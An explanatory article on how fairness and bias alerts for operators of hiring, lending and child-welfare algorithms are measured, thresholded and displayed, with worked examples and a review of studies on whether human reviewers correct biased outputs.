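# Fairness and bias alerts for the people who oversee algorithms: how they are displayed and whether anyone acts on them

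## What a fairness alert is and who receives it

A fairness alert is a message or visual mark shown to someone who oversees an algorithm when a measured difference between groups of people is outside a set limit. Employers use algorithms to screen job applicants, banks to grant loans and public bodies to assign services. Any of these systems may favour one sex, age band or ethnic group over another. Someone who reads the decisions one at a time is unlikely to notice this, because the pattern exists only across many decisions. Monitoring software generates the alert by counting the decisions for each group and comparing the counts.

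These alerts go to operators, the people who monitor the system or decide cases with its help. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations to have people oversee high-risk systems, including hiring systems. An alert matters only if it improves decisions. An operator can see, understand and click on an alert, and the next month's decisions can still be just as unfair.

### One month of hiring recommendations

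Suppose a company uses a system that reads job applications and recommends some applicants for interview. In one month, 200 people from group A and 200 from group B apply, and the system recommends 60 from A and 42 from B. The selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the system recommends, is 30% for A and 21% for B. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so B's is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70.

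Hiring tools typically flag a ratio below 0.8, according to *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The number comes from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1978 guidelines (EEOC, 2024). The US Justice Department called the guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026, and by October a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The invented company uses 0.8 as its alert threshold, so its ratio of 0.70 triggers an alert. With six more recommendations in group B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and no alert would have appeared on the dashboard.

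In group A, 80 of the 200 applicants were qualified for the job, and the system recommended 48 of them. In group B, 50 were qualified, and the system recommended 30. The true positive rate, the share of qualified applicants whom the system recommends, is 60% in both groups. The gap is zero, so an alert set on that measure does not appear.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
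| Recommended | 60 | 42 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 21% |
| Qualified | 80 | 50 |
| Qualified and recommended | 48 | 30 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| Unqualified and recommended | 12 | 12 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 8% |

Both results are right. They differ because the groups contain different shares of qualified people, 40% in A and 25% in B, and the selection rate depends on that share:

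selection rate = (true positive rate × share qualified) + (false positive rate × share unqualified)

Group A: (0.60 × 0.40) + (0.10 × 0.60) = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30

Group B: (0.60 × 0.25) + (0.08 × 0.75) = 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21

The second term is 0.06 in both groups. The whole nine-point difference comes from the first term, because the groups have the same true positive rate but different shares of qualified people.

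The company therefore cannot satisfy both measures simply by recommending more people from B. To match A's 30%, the system would have to recommend 18 more of them. If all 18 came from the 20 qualified people it had passed over, the true positive rate in B would rise to 96%, against 60% in A, and the other alert would appear. If all 18 were unqualified, the true positive rates would stay equal, but half of the people recommended from B would be unable to do the job. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, raise this second possibility as the standard objection to equal selection rates.

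Some tools compare groups by subtraction instead of division. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present software that watches a decision system while it runs and issues a warning when a condition of this kind fails:

|P(recommended | group A) − P(recommended | group B)| ≤ ε

P is a probability that the software estimates from the decisions so far, and ε is the largest difference the organisation will tolerate. For the true positive rate, the same formula counts only qualified people. In the hiring example, the difference is 0.09 for the first version and 0 for the second. A company that tolerated a difference of 0.10 would get no alert from either, although the impact ratio for the same month is well below 0.8. Equalised odds, a stricter test, also limits the gap in false positive rates, which is two percentage points in this example.

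Whether the true positive rate is the better measure, and the first alert a mistake, depends on who decided that 80 people in A and 50 in B were qualified. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, built fairness monitoring for one of Europe's leading job platforms and found that nobody could label candidates as qualified by hand at that scale. The alternative was to rely on an algorithm's matching scores, which may themselves be biased. If the invented company's standard undervalues people in group B, for instance by marking down career breaks, then more than 50 people in B are actually qualified and the equal true positive rates hide the problem. The selection rate's main advantage is that it can be calculated without judging who is qualified, but for the same reason it cannot separate a biased system from a difference in the applicants.

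Neither figure settles whether a system discriminates unlawfully. He and colleagues point out that a European court may find discrimination in a system that passes a fairness measure, and may accept a disparity that has an objective justification. They treat an alert as a sign of risk that someone should investigate.

### Group alerts and case warnings

The alert at 0.70 is a group alert, which concerns many decisions taken together, in this case a month of them. Commercial monitoring products also offer group alerts. DataRobot's *Fairness tab* marks a protected feature, such as gender, as below threshold, charts each group's scores and how they change over time, and can notify staff by email. In the tool that Baumeister and colleagues built, a dashed horizontal line shows the limit and red vertical bars mark when the system was outside it.

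An operator cannot tell from a group alert which individual decisions were wrong. The impact ratio is calculated only from the number of people in each group and the number recommended (60 of 200 in group A and 42 of 200 in group B), so recommending any other 42 people from group B would also have produced 0.70. Of the 158 people the system turned down in group B, 20 were qualified. It also turned down 32 qualified people in group A, and the ratio does not identify any of them. An alert can also occur when every decision is correct. If the system had recommended all 80 qualified people in group A, all 50 in group B and no one else, the selection rates would have been 40% and 25%, and the impact ratio would have been 0.625, lower than the 0.70 that raised the alert.

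Privacy rules can make it harder to connect an alert to individuals. In the protocol that He and colleagues designed, software splits each candidate's group membership into two numbers, neither of which reveals the group on its own. The hiring company keeps one number and an outside body keeps the other, and their joint calculation reveals only group totals. Even with the alert, an operator at the company could not list the rejected members of group B.

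A case warning is a bias warning that appears beside an individual decision. Only some are specific to that decision. The monitor in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) flags a particular output as possibly unfair so that a person checks it. Other case warnings describe the model as a whole. In the parole experiment by Daish and colleagues, participants read a prisoner's profile and an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole, together with a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The chart was a reason to be careful with all of that model's recommendations, but it was not evidence that the one on the screen was mistaken. In the hiring company, a note reading "impact ratio for group B: 0.70" beside a single application would have the same limitation.

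### Who gets the alert

Three kinds of operator may receive a fairness alert: an engineer who watches the model, a caseworker who decides individual cases with its help, and a manager who has the authority to change or stop the system. In a small company, one person may fill two of these roles.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use a hypothetical hiring system to show how the three roles differ. The system transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio causes transcription errors, which can lower the rating and are more frequent when English is not the applicant's first language. A hiring manager, who fills the caseworker's role, has a warning tool that shows the audio quality and the rate of wrongly transcribed words for each applicant. The manager's remedy is to ignore the AI's rating and assess the applicant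 independently. A technician has a dashboard with several fairness measures and warnings about benchmarks that are out of bounds, and can warn the others or switch off the rating module. A compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is really one of fairness, and can also switch off the module and propose a repair.

In this design, the fairness measures go to someone who doesn't decide about applicants. The caseworker, who does, doesn't see those measures but gets a warning about a possible cause of unfairness in the case at hand. This division seems sensible because a caseworker can check such a warning.

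If the invented company had sent its group alert to the caseworkers instead, each would have had to guess what to do with it. One might read the applications from group B more carefully, while another might approve a few more of them. The engineer can look for a cause, such as a requirement that excludes many people in B and has little to do with the job. The manager can drop that requirement, suspend the recommendations or have someone reread the 158 rejected applications, but a caseworker can do none of this.

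### From disparity to correction

A fairness alert helps only if someone measures the disparity and the software flags it. An operator then has to notice the flag, understand it and act on it, and the action has to correct the unfairness. Gaube and colleagues list similar conditions for human oversight in general: the right information must be available, people must detect and interpret it, they must be able to act, and a workable intervention must exist.

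Fairness often can't be measured because the necessary data is missing. With few exceptions, European data protection law forbids companies from processing information about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. The monitoring trial that He and colleagues ran covered nearly 1.8 million job applications, but it compared candidates only by age and gender, which they had volunteered, so it could not have detected an ethnic disparity. The true positive rate also depends on actual outcomes, and DataRobot can compute it only after the customer uploads them.

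A measured disparity goes unflagged if the organisation has chosen a different measure, as in the hiring example, or has set no threshold. The job platform had trouble defining thresholds that were legally and contextually appropriate, which restricted its use of the system for automatic alerts. An alert can also be a false alarm, meaning that the unfairness it reports does not exist. The 0.70 alert is correct as a report of unequal selection rates, but it is a false alarm if its wording suggests that the system passes over qualified people in B more often than in A.

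Operators also overlook what is on the screen. When Verheyden and colleagues piloted a fairness dashboard with five people from a human resources company, they did not notice warnings that a group was too small for reliable results. Repetition can make this worse through alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts as they receive more of them. Fairness monitoring can produce many alerts. In *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, Law, Malik and colleagues (2020) tested a model that sorted employees into three performance grades. Their software computed ten measures for every group and could flag each one for a person to review.

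People can point to the worst-treated group on a dashboard without knowing what the number beside it means. In the main study by Verheyden and colleagues, 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers used the finished dashboard, and 42 of the 70 correctly named the most disadvantaged group. The median score on a later test of how the dashboard and its measures worked was only 43%, and a higher score did not predict who found the right group. The researchers had told participants to look for bias, so the study did not test whether busy staff would have looked without being told. Professionals had difficulty too. He and colleagues report that getting developers, product and sales teams, and clients to read the results correctly was harder than computing them.

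An operator who understands the alert may still do nothing. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) links this over-reliance to failures to detect unfair outputs. A decision that goes against the system's recommendation is an override, as when a bias warning leads a caseworker to interview a rejected applicant. Medical studies use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for dismissing an alert and continuing, as when a doctor closes a drug warning and prescribes the drug anyway.

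Acting on an alert may not fix the problem either. Suppose the manager at the invented company tells the engineer to lower the cut-off score for group B until the system recommends 48 people. The impact ratio rises to 0.80 and the alert disappears. The dashboard looks the same whether the six additional people come from the 20 qualified applicants the system had passed over or from the 138 unqualified ones it had rightly turned down.

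## Finding out what reviewers catch without an alert

An alert is worth adding only if operators make better decisions with it than without it. An organisation therefore needs a baseline record of how its staff handle the system's recommendations before it adds the alert. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) applies a similar test to human oversight in general, calling it effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

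Suppose the caseworkers at the invented hiring company review the month's recommendations with no alert on the screen. They drop six of the 60 people the system recommended from group A and add six of the people it turned down from group B. The company now interviews 54 people from A (27%) and 48 from B (24%), which raises the impact ratio from 0.70 to 0.89. If the company then installs an alert and the next month's interviews also come out at 0.89, the alert has probably added nothing, but a manager who compared 0.89 with the system's 0.70 would think the alert had worked.

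An alert is useful only if people do better with it than they do using the same system without it. Instead of comparing these two groups, published studies often compare people who have no alert with the system running unsupervised, or with staff before the system was introduced. The same workers can look much better against one of these baselines than against the other.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

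In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, which stood in for doing a job. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant had performed.

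They used these results to train two kinds of model, which they called fair and generic. The fair model predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The generic model also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. It was also more accurate, at about 91% against 85%, although the researchers did not test either model on a separate set of applicants.

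The main experiment involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had recommendations from the fair model and 477 from the generic one. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Hiring professionals earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums, and bankers earned whatever their borrower had paid back. Participants with a model saw the applicant's six characteristics, each marked with pluses or minuses, and an overall grade. Someone using the generic model could see a man get two pluses for his gender and a woman get two minuses for hers.

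At the start, the researchers had also given these participants a general notice that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, so the experiment does not quite test unaided reviewers. The participants did not get the warnings that other experiments have placed beside each decision.

Participants followed both models loosely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no less likely to follow the generic model than the fair one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model.

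The generic model still changed which applicants participants chose. Participants who decided alone favoured women, although 51% of all participants had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. This preference for women disappeared among participants who used the fair model and turned into discrimination against women among those who used the generic model. Participants who decided alone also favoured Germans, but the fair model did not reduce this preference, and those who used the generic model discriminated against Italians.

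The participants often went against the generic model, but not in a way that cancelled its bias. A company that counted overrides might have concluded that its reviewers were keeping the system in check. The count would have shown that reviewers disagreed with the system, but not whether they could tell its unfair outputs from its fair ones, which is what sensitivity, or d′, measures.

German participants tended to prefer German applicants, and Italian participants tended to prefer Italian ones. These preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as with no model. As a result, some overrides of the fair model reintroduced a bias that the researchers had removed.

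The experiment paid participants for choosing productive applicants and gave them nothing for being fair, so anyone who ignored the generic model on principle could expect to lose money. The results therefore show how professionals behave when fairness costs them money, and the same people might have caught the bias if finding it had been their job.

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants, who described a similar conflict at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. The Joint Research Centre's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction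 on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. That would amount to a group report on the reviewers themselves, which the experiment did not test.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

Evidence from real recruitment looks more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender system has first offered them a list of 100 candidates, which they can check or skip.

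The study covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted, which gives an impact ratio with men as the comparison group. They inferred gender from first names where candidates had not stated it. For the system alone, they calculated what would have happened if Jobindex had contacted the same number of top-ranked candidates for each job as the recruiter did.

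| Who chose the candidates | Jobs | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|
| System alone (hypothetical) | 58,765 | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who checked the list | 37,070 | 0.854 |
| – candidates taken from the list | | 0.791 |
| – candidates found by searching afterwards | | 0.876 |

Women did best when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then searched for themselves. The advantage over skipping the list is small, at 0.041. (The paper's text gives 0.063, which doesn't match its own averages.)

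It would be tempting to conclude that checking the list made recruiters fairer, but the recruiters decided for themselves when to check it. They often based that decision on how hard the job looked and which industry it was in, so the two sets of jobs may differ in ways that affect the ratio. Suppose recruiters reach a ratio of 0.6 on building jobs and 1.0 on office jobs, whether or not they check the list. If building jobs make up 60% of the skipped jobs and 40% of the checked ones, the averages are:

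Skipped: (0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 1.0) = 0.76

Checked: (0.4 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 1.0) = 0.84

The list has no effect in this example, yet the difference is about twice the one at Jobindex. Choosing at random which jobs came with a list would deal with the problem, because building jobs would then be about equally common in both sets, as would every other kind of job, including kinds that nobody had thought to record.

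A comparison without random assignment can still describe what happened, and it can be persuasive when both figures come from the same jobs. On the 37,070 jobs where recruiters checked the list, the system's top-ranked candidates would have given a ratio of 0.710, while the recruiters' final choices gave 0.854. The recruiters' lists were more balanced than the system's would have been, and a different mix of jobs can't explain the gap.

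It is less clear why they did so. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, so they could not count the women on a list. Kaya and Bogers suggest closer scrutiny as a reason, because the ratio rose from 0.734 among candidates the recruiters saw to 0.783 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted. They also suspect that the system learned old biases from the years when recruiters could see names and photos. If so, some of the rise that looks like the result of human oversight may have come from hiding those details.

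The ratio also varies widely by occupation, which the average doesn't show. It was 0.37 in telecommunications and 0.49 in iron and metal work. Women did worse than men in about 85% of the 87 job categories. Recruiters at Jobindex may need little help with the overall figure but a lot of help with particular trades.

### Teachers who checked an AI's marks

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) examines whether reviewers treat a machine's mistake differently from a colleague's. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out that the mark was wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers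 also randomly varied whether the mark was attributed to a colleague or an AI.

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away from the fair mark. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers were about 1.4 points away on average if they thought it came from a colleague, and about 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). When the suggestion was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

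Teachers were more willing to accept underrating when they thought a machine had done it. This matters for fairness alerts because a biased hiring system harms people by underrating them, although the exercise did not involve bias against any group. The label's effect was modest, and a larger problem is that teachers left nearly half of the error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it and had the evidence in front of them. Each teacher marked only one exercise, for a 50-cent donation to charity, and might take more care with a real student.

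The extra deference to AI was clear among teachers who were confident with technology but not among other teachers, although the comparison between the two groups is uncertain. An organisation should not assume that its most technically confident staff will be its best reviewers.

### Child welfare workers who corrected the score

The best-known evidence that staff can correct an algorithm comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there take reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016 a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores the default is to investigate, and only a supervisor can decide otherwise.

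For more than a year, some of the scores were wrong because a fault fed incorrect data, often zeros, into the calculation. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later compared the scores workers had seen with the scores they should have seen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have been right to investigate more of the underrated cases, since more than half of those they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other cases they investigated.

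Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They treated overrated cases differently only at the top of the scale. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation purely because of the fault, compared with 66% of all marked cases.

Nothing in the study indicates that these corrections led the workers to the fault itself. A worker who thinks one score looks too low can correct that case without learning that hundreds of others are wrong for the same reason. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the data behind each score. A group alert could also help reveal it, even though the individual reviewers are good.

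The faulty scores were not a test of racial bias, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the tool arrived. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, looked at race directly by comparing the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The policy would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates of Black and white children, compared with 9 under the workers' decisions.

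The county then sent the researchers better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the work and got these results:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) | Gap in the original analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
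| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9 |

The workers still look much fairer than the tool alone. But the gap was already 7.8 points before they had the tool, so on this comparison very little changed. The choice of imaginary tool-only policy also somewhat favours the workers. It would have investigated 58% of all children, well above the workers' rate for either race, and in the original analysis only one other cut-off between 10 and 20 gave a larger gap. But the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off. The tool alone had seemed more accurate than the workers, but with the new data it seemed slightly less accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

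Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison with an unsupervised tool is purely theoretical, since nobody designed the tool to run that way. They compared decisions before and after its introduction, using records from 2010 to 2020, and found that it reduced the 11-point racial gap in investigations by 3.3 points. This finding calls for some caution because two of the three authors helped write the report on the tool's development. In a randomised study elsewhere, *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills gave some child protection workers access to a risk score and found that it also reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. Only about 4% of the children in that system were Black, so the result may not apply in a place like Allegheny County, where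 more than half of reports involve a Black child.

These findings are compatible because workers can improve on the tool while the tool improves on what the workers did before. The Jobindex averages show the same pattern. None of the studies tested a fairness alert, but they suggest that an alert in a setting like the hotline has less to correct than the tool's own figures imply.

### What the hotline workers had

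The hotline workers had information that the tool lacked. They heard the call and could read the county's original records, which were correct even while the score was wrong. Cheng and colleagues watched one caseworker handle a report about a family that scored 20, the maximum. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing. Participants in the Joint Research Centre experiment saw only the six characteristics that the generic model used, so all they could do was weigh them differently.

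Outside information can also narrow a racial gap without anyone trying to. Many hotline workers thought the tool overrated families with a long history of welfare or public health services, so they discounted the score for those families. Black families are more likely to have such a history, so discounting the score helped them more. Some workers deliberately allowed for racial bias in who gets reported, while others said they never looked at race. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Cheng and colleagues did these interviews in 2021, at least three years after the decisions in their data, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

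Information can't be the whole explanation, because the Greek teachers had all the information they needed and still left much of the error in place. The order of work may matter. A hotline caseworker gathers the facts, assesses the risk and makes a recommendation before running the tool, whereas the teachers saw the wrong mark at the same time as the student's answers. Hotline staff also often ask colleagues across the room about a difficult report, and a supervisor reviews every report.

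The studies differ less clearly in how free reviewers were to disagree with the tool. Participants in the Joint Research Centre experiment could choose whomever they liked, while hotline supervisors had to document their reasons for rejecting a mandatory investigation. The supervisors still rejected investigations for 21% of the children concerned. They had a recognised procedure for overriding the tool, and the professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed asked for guidance of that kind.

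Time probably also helps. De-Arteaga and colleagues list having time to inspect the records among the likely reasons for the workers' success. At Jobindex, managers tell recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the ratio varied from month to month. Neither study measured the effect of time separately, and no one has varied these conditions one by one in a real workplace.

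Reviewers also differ in experience. The hotline workers in the 2016–2017 data had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions stayed closer to the scores than did those of senior colleagues who had worked without the scores. As experienced staff leave, reviewers may catch fewer of the tool's mistakes even if the tool doesn't change. A baseline from the first year would then overstate how well current staff catch mistakes, and the organisation would need to measure it again before deciding that an alert is unnecessary.

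## Setting the threshold that triggers an alert

An alert threshold is a single number, such as an impact ratio of 0.8. How often results cross it also depends on the fairness measure, the comparison group, the time period, the minimum group size and whether a difference must be statistically significant.

### What to measure

In the invented hiring company's month, the impact ratio triggered an alert but the true positive rate gap did not. Measures with similar names can disagree too. *Ethical Fairness Monitoring*, a guide to ModelOp's monitoring software, gives sample results for a model that rates borrowers. Women received one third of the model's positive predictions and men received two thirds, so the figure labelled "statistical parity" is 0.5, below the example's limit of 0.8. But the model gave a positive prediction to 43% of women and 48% of men, so the figure labelled "impact parity"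 is 0.89 and passes. The first figure is low mainly because only about 36% of the people in the data are women, so a customer who chose that measure by its name would get an alert that mainly reflects who applied, not how the model rated them.

The organisation also has to decide which stage to measure. Under the EEOC guidelines, US agencies looked first at the whole selection process, and did not usually examine individual steps if the overall result was acceptable. When the invented company's caseworkers changed 12 of the system's choices, the ratio rose from 0.70 for recommendations to 0.89 for interviews. An alert based on interviews would not have appeared that month, although the system's recommendations were as uneven as before. The engineer needs the recommendation ratio to find faults in the system, but the interview ratio is closer to what happened to applicants.

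### Which group to compare with

The impact ratio compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, so a tiny group can distort the results for everyone else. Suppose ten people from a third group, C, also apply, and the system recommends five of them. C's selection rate is 50%, which lowers B's ratio from 0.70 to 0.42 and A's from 1 to 0.60, so both large groups now have alerts.

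A fixed reference group avoids this problem, but the alert then needs both a lower and an upper limit. ModelOp's software uses whichever group comes first in the data unless the customer changes it. If that group is B, the ratio for A is 0.30 / 0.21 = 1.43, and a lower limit of 0.8 alone would miss the disparity. ModelOp's example therefore also sets an upper limit of 1.25, which is 1 / 0.8. IBM lets customers specify the reference group, which is safer than relying on the order of the rows. Baumeister and colleagues use no reference group in their main example and instead subtract the lowest group's rate from the highest.

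### Where the 0.8 limit comes from

Under the four-fifths rule in the EEOC guidelines, agencies would generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference could still count if it was significant "in both statistical and practical terms". A larger one might not count if it was based on small numbers and was not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive had brought in an unusual set of applicants.

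Monitoring products use the guidelines' 0.8 threshold but leave out the exceptions. DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness reference* gives 0.8 as the default limit, which customers can change, and states that interviewing 80% of men but only 40% of women breaks the law. That overstates the rule, because the guidelines treated a low ratio as evidence and let employers justify it.

The rule's legal standing has also weakened. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed that department's copy of the guidelines on 26 October 2026, and the Justice Department has concluded that the EEOC's version violates the Constitution. But the Justice Department's opinion does not amend federal employment discrimination law, and people can still bring private or state-law claims over unequal outcomes (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines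 Violate the Constitution*, 2026). A company can still use 0.8 as an internal limit, but it needs a reason other than legal obligation.

Raghavan and Kim (2024) also object that developers who adopt courts' statistical tests as fairness measures use them as targets when building a model, whereas courts use them after the fact to decide whether a practice deserves closer scrutiny. An alert that leads to an investigation is close to the courts' use, but an engineer who only adjusts the system until the alert disappears is treating the threshold as a target.

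### A ratio or a gap

A ratio exaggerates differences when a system selects very few people. If a system recommends four of 200 people from group A and two of 200 from group B, the ratio is 0.50, although two more recommendations for group B would remove the difference. A ratio can also hide large differences when a system selects almost everyone. A lender that approves 190 of 200 applicants from group A and 160 of 200 from group B has a ratio of 0.84, which is above the limit, but it rejects 40 people from group B and only ten from group A.

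A fixed gap threshold of 0.10 would work better in both cases, but it misses the disparity in the hiring example, where the gap is 0.09. It is also useless for highly selective systems, since an employer that recommended 9% of group A and nobody from group B would never get an alert. A gap threshold therefore suits decisions where a large share of people get a favourable outcome, and the organisation has to set it based on the usual selection rate.

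### How long a period to count

Suppose an update makes the hiring system unfair in the last week of a month. In each of the first three weeks, it recommends 15 of 50 people from group A and 15 of 50 from group B. In the fourth, it recommends 15 from A and six from B. The ratio for that week is 0.40, which triggers an alert, but the ratio for the whole month is 51 / 60 = 0.85, which doesn't.

Counting everything since the system's launch is slower still. If the system had recommended 60 people a month from each group for a year, and after the update recommended only 24 a month from B, the overall ratio would take six months to fall to 0.80:

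(12 × 60 + 6 × 24) / (18 × 60) = 864 / 1,080 = 0.80

Averaging over a long period can also hide a regular pattern. Baumeister and colleagues used their software, FairMon, to examine content moderation at the Google Play Store in December 2025. Automated systems made more than 90% of the decisions about English and Italian content throughout the month. For German content, the daily share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends, a pattern that a single monthly figure would have concealed.

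The drawback of a short period is that it contains fewer people, so chance has more influence on the result.

### How small a group can be

A fair system can cross a limit by luck. Suppose the system's true selection rate is 30% for both groups, and n people apply from each. Group B falls below the 0.8 ratio when its observed rate minus 0.8 times A's is negative. On average that quantity is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06, and its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies by chance, is:

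√(0.3 × 0.7 × (1 + 0.8²) / n)

With 50 people per group, the standard deviation is 0.083, so the average is less than one standard deviation above zero. By the normal approximation, B falls below the limit about 23% of the time. With 500 per group, the standard deviation is 0.026 and the chance is about 1%.

Those figures are for a group named in advance. The company would also get an alert if A's rate fell below 0.8 times B's, which doubles the chance of an alert.

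| People per group | Group B below 0.8 | Either group below 0.8 | Gap above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 47% | 28% |
| 100 | 15% | 31% | 12% |
| 200 | 7% | 15% | 3% |
| 500 | 1% | 2% | under 0.1% |

At the invented company, with 200 applicants per group, a perfectly even-handed system would trigger an alert on the ratio about once every seven months. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979) warned of such false alarms soon after the rule appeared, and found that the rule would also miss many real cases of discrimination.

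The usual remedy is a minimum group size. DataRobot's *Per-Class Bias* describes a chart that marks a group as having too little data if it has fewer than 100 rows, or if it has 100 to 1,000 rows and is less than a tenth the size of the largest group. This rule excludes the worst cases, but two groups of 100 would pass it and still produce a false alarm 31% of the time at these selection rates. The company would need about 500 people in each group to lower the false alarm rate to 2%.

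### Whether to require a statistical test

A significance test takes group size into account. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the system's true selection rates were equal. By convention, a difference is significant if p is below 0.05. In the hiring example, the system recommended 102 of all 400 applicants, or 25.5%, so the calculation is:

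z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.09 / 0.0436 = 2.06

A z of 2.06 corresponds to a two-sided p of about 0.04, so the difference is barely significant at the 0.05 level. A common continuity correction, which accounts for people being counted in whole numbers, raises p to 0.051. The company would get an alert only without the correction, so it has to decide whether to apply it before seeing the results.

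The three rules give different answers for the four sets of results below.

| Selected from A and from B | Impact ratio (limit 0.8) | Gap (limit 0.10) | p (limit 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 and 42 of 200 | 0.70, alert | 0.09, no alert | 0.04, alert |
| 4 of 200 and 2 of 200 | 0.50, alert | 0.01, no alert | 0.41, no alert |
| 190 of 200 and 160 of 200 | 0.84, no alert | 0.15, alert | under 0.001, alert |
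| 1,500 of 5,000 and 1,400 of 5,000 | 0.93, no alert | 0.02, no alert | 0.03, alert |

The last row shows the main weakness of using a significance test alone. A p-value measures how hard a difference is to explain by chance, not how much the difference matters. With enough people, even a difference of two percentage points triggers an alert, so a large job platform would get alerts about differences too small to justify an investigation.

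With small groups, the test instead tends to miss real differences. If the true selection rates are 30% and 21% and each group has 50 people, the test detects the difference only 18% of the time, while the 0.8 ratio threshold flags it 65% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence of fairness when few people have applied.

Requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant difference removes the alerts in the second and fourth rows. It also removes the alert for the lender in the third row, whose disparity is probably the most serious of the four. The lender could keep that alert by calculating the ratio on rejections, where B's rate is four times A's.

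### What happens over many checks

A 5% false alarm rate sounds low for a single check, but organisations run many. The software that Law and colleagues tested calculated ten measures for every group, so two groups would already mean 20 checks. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

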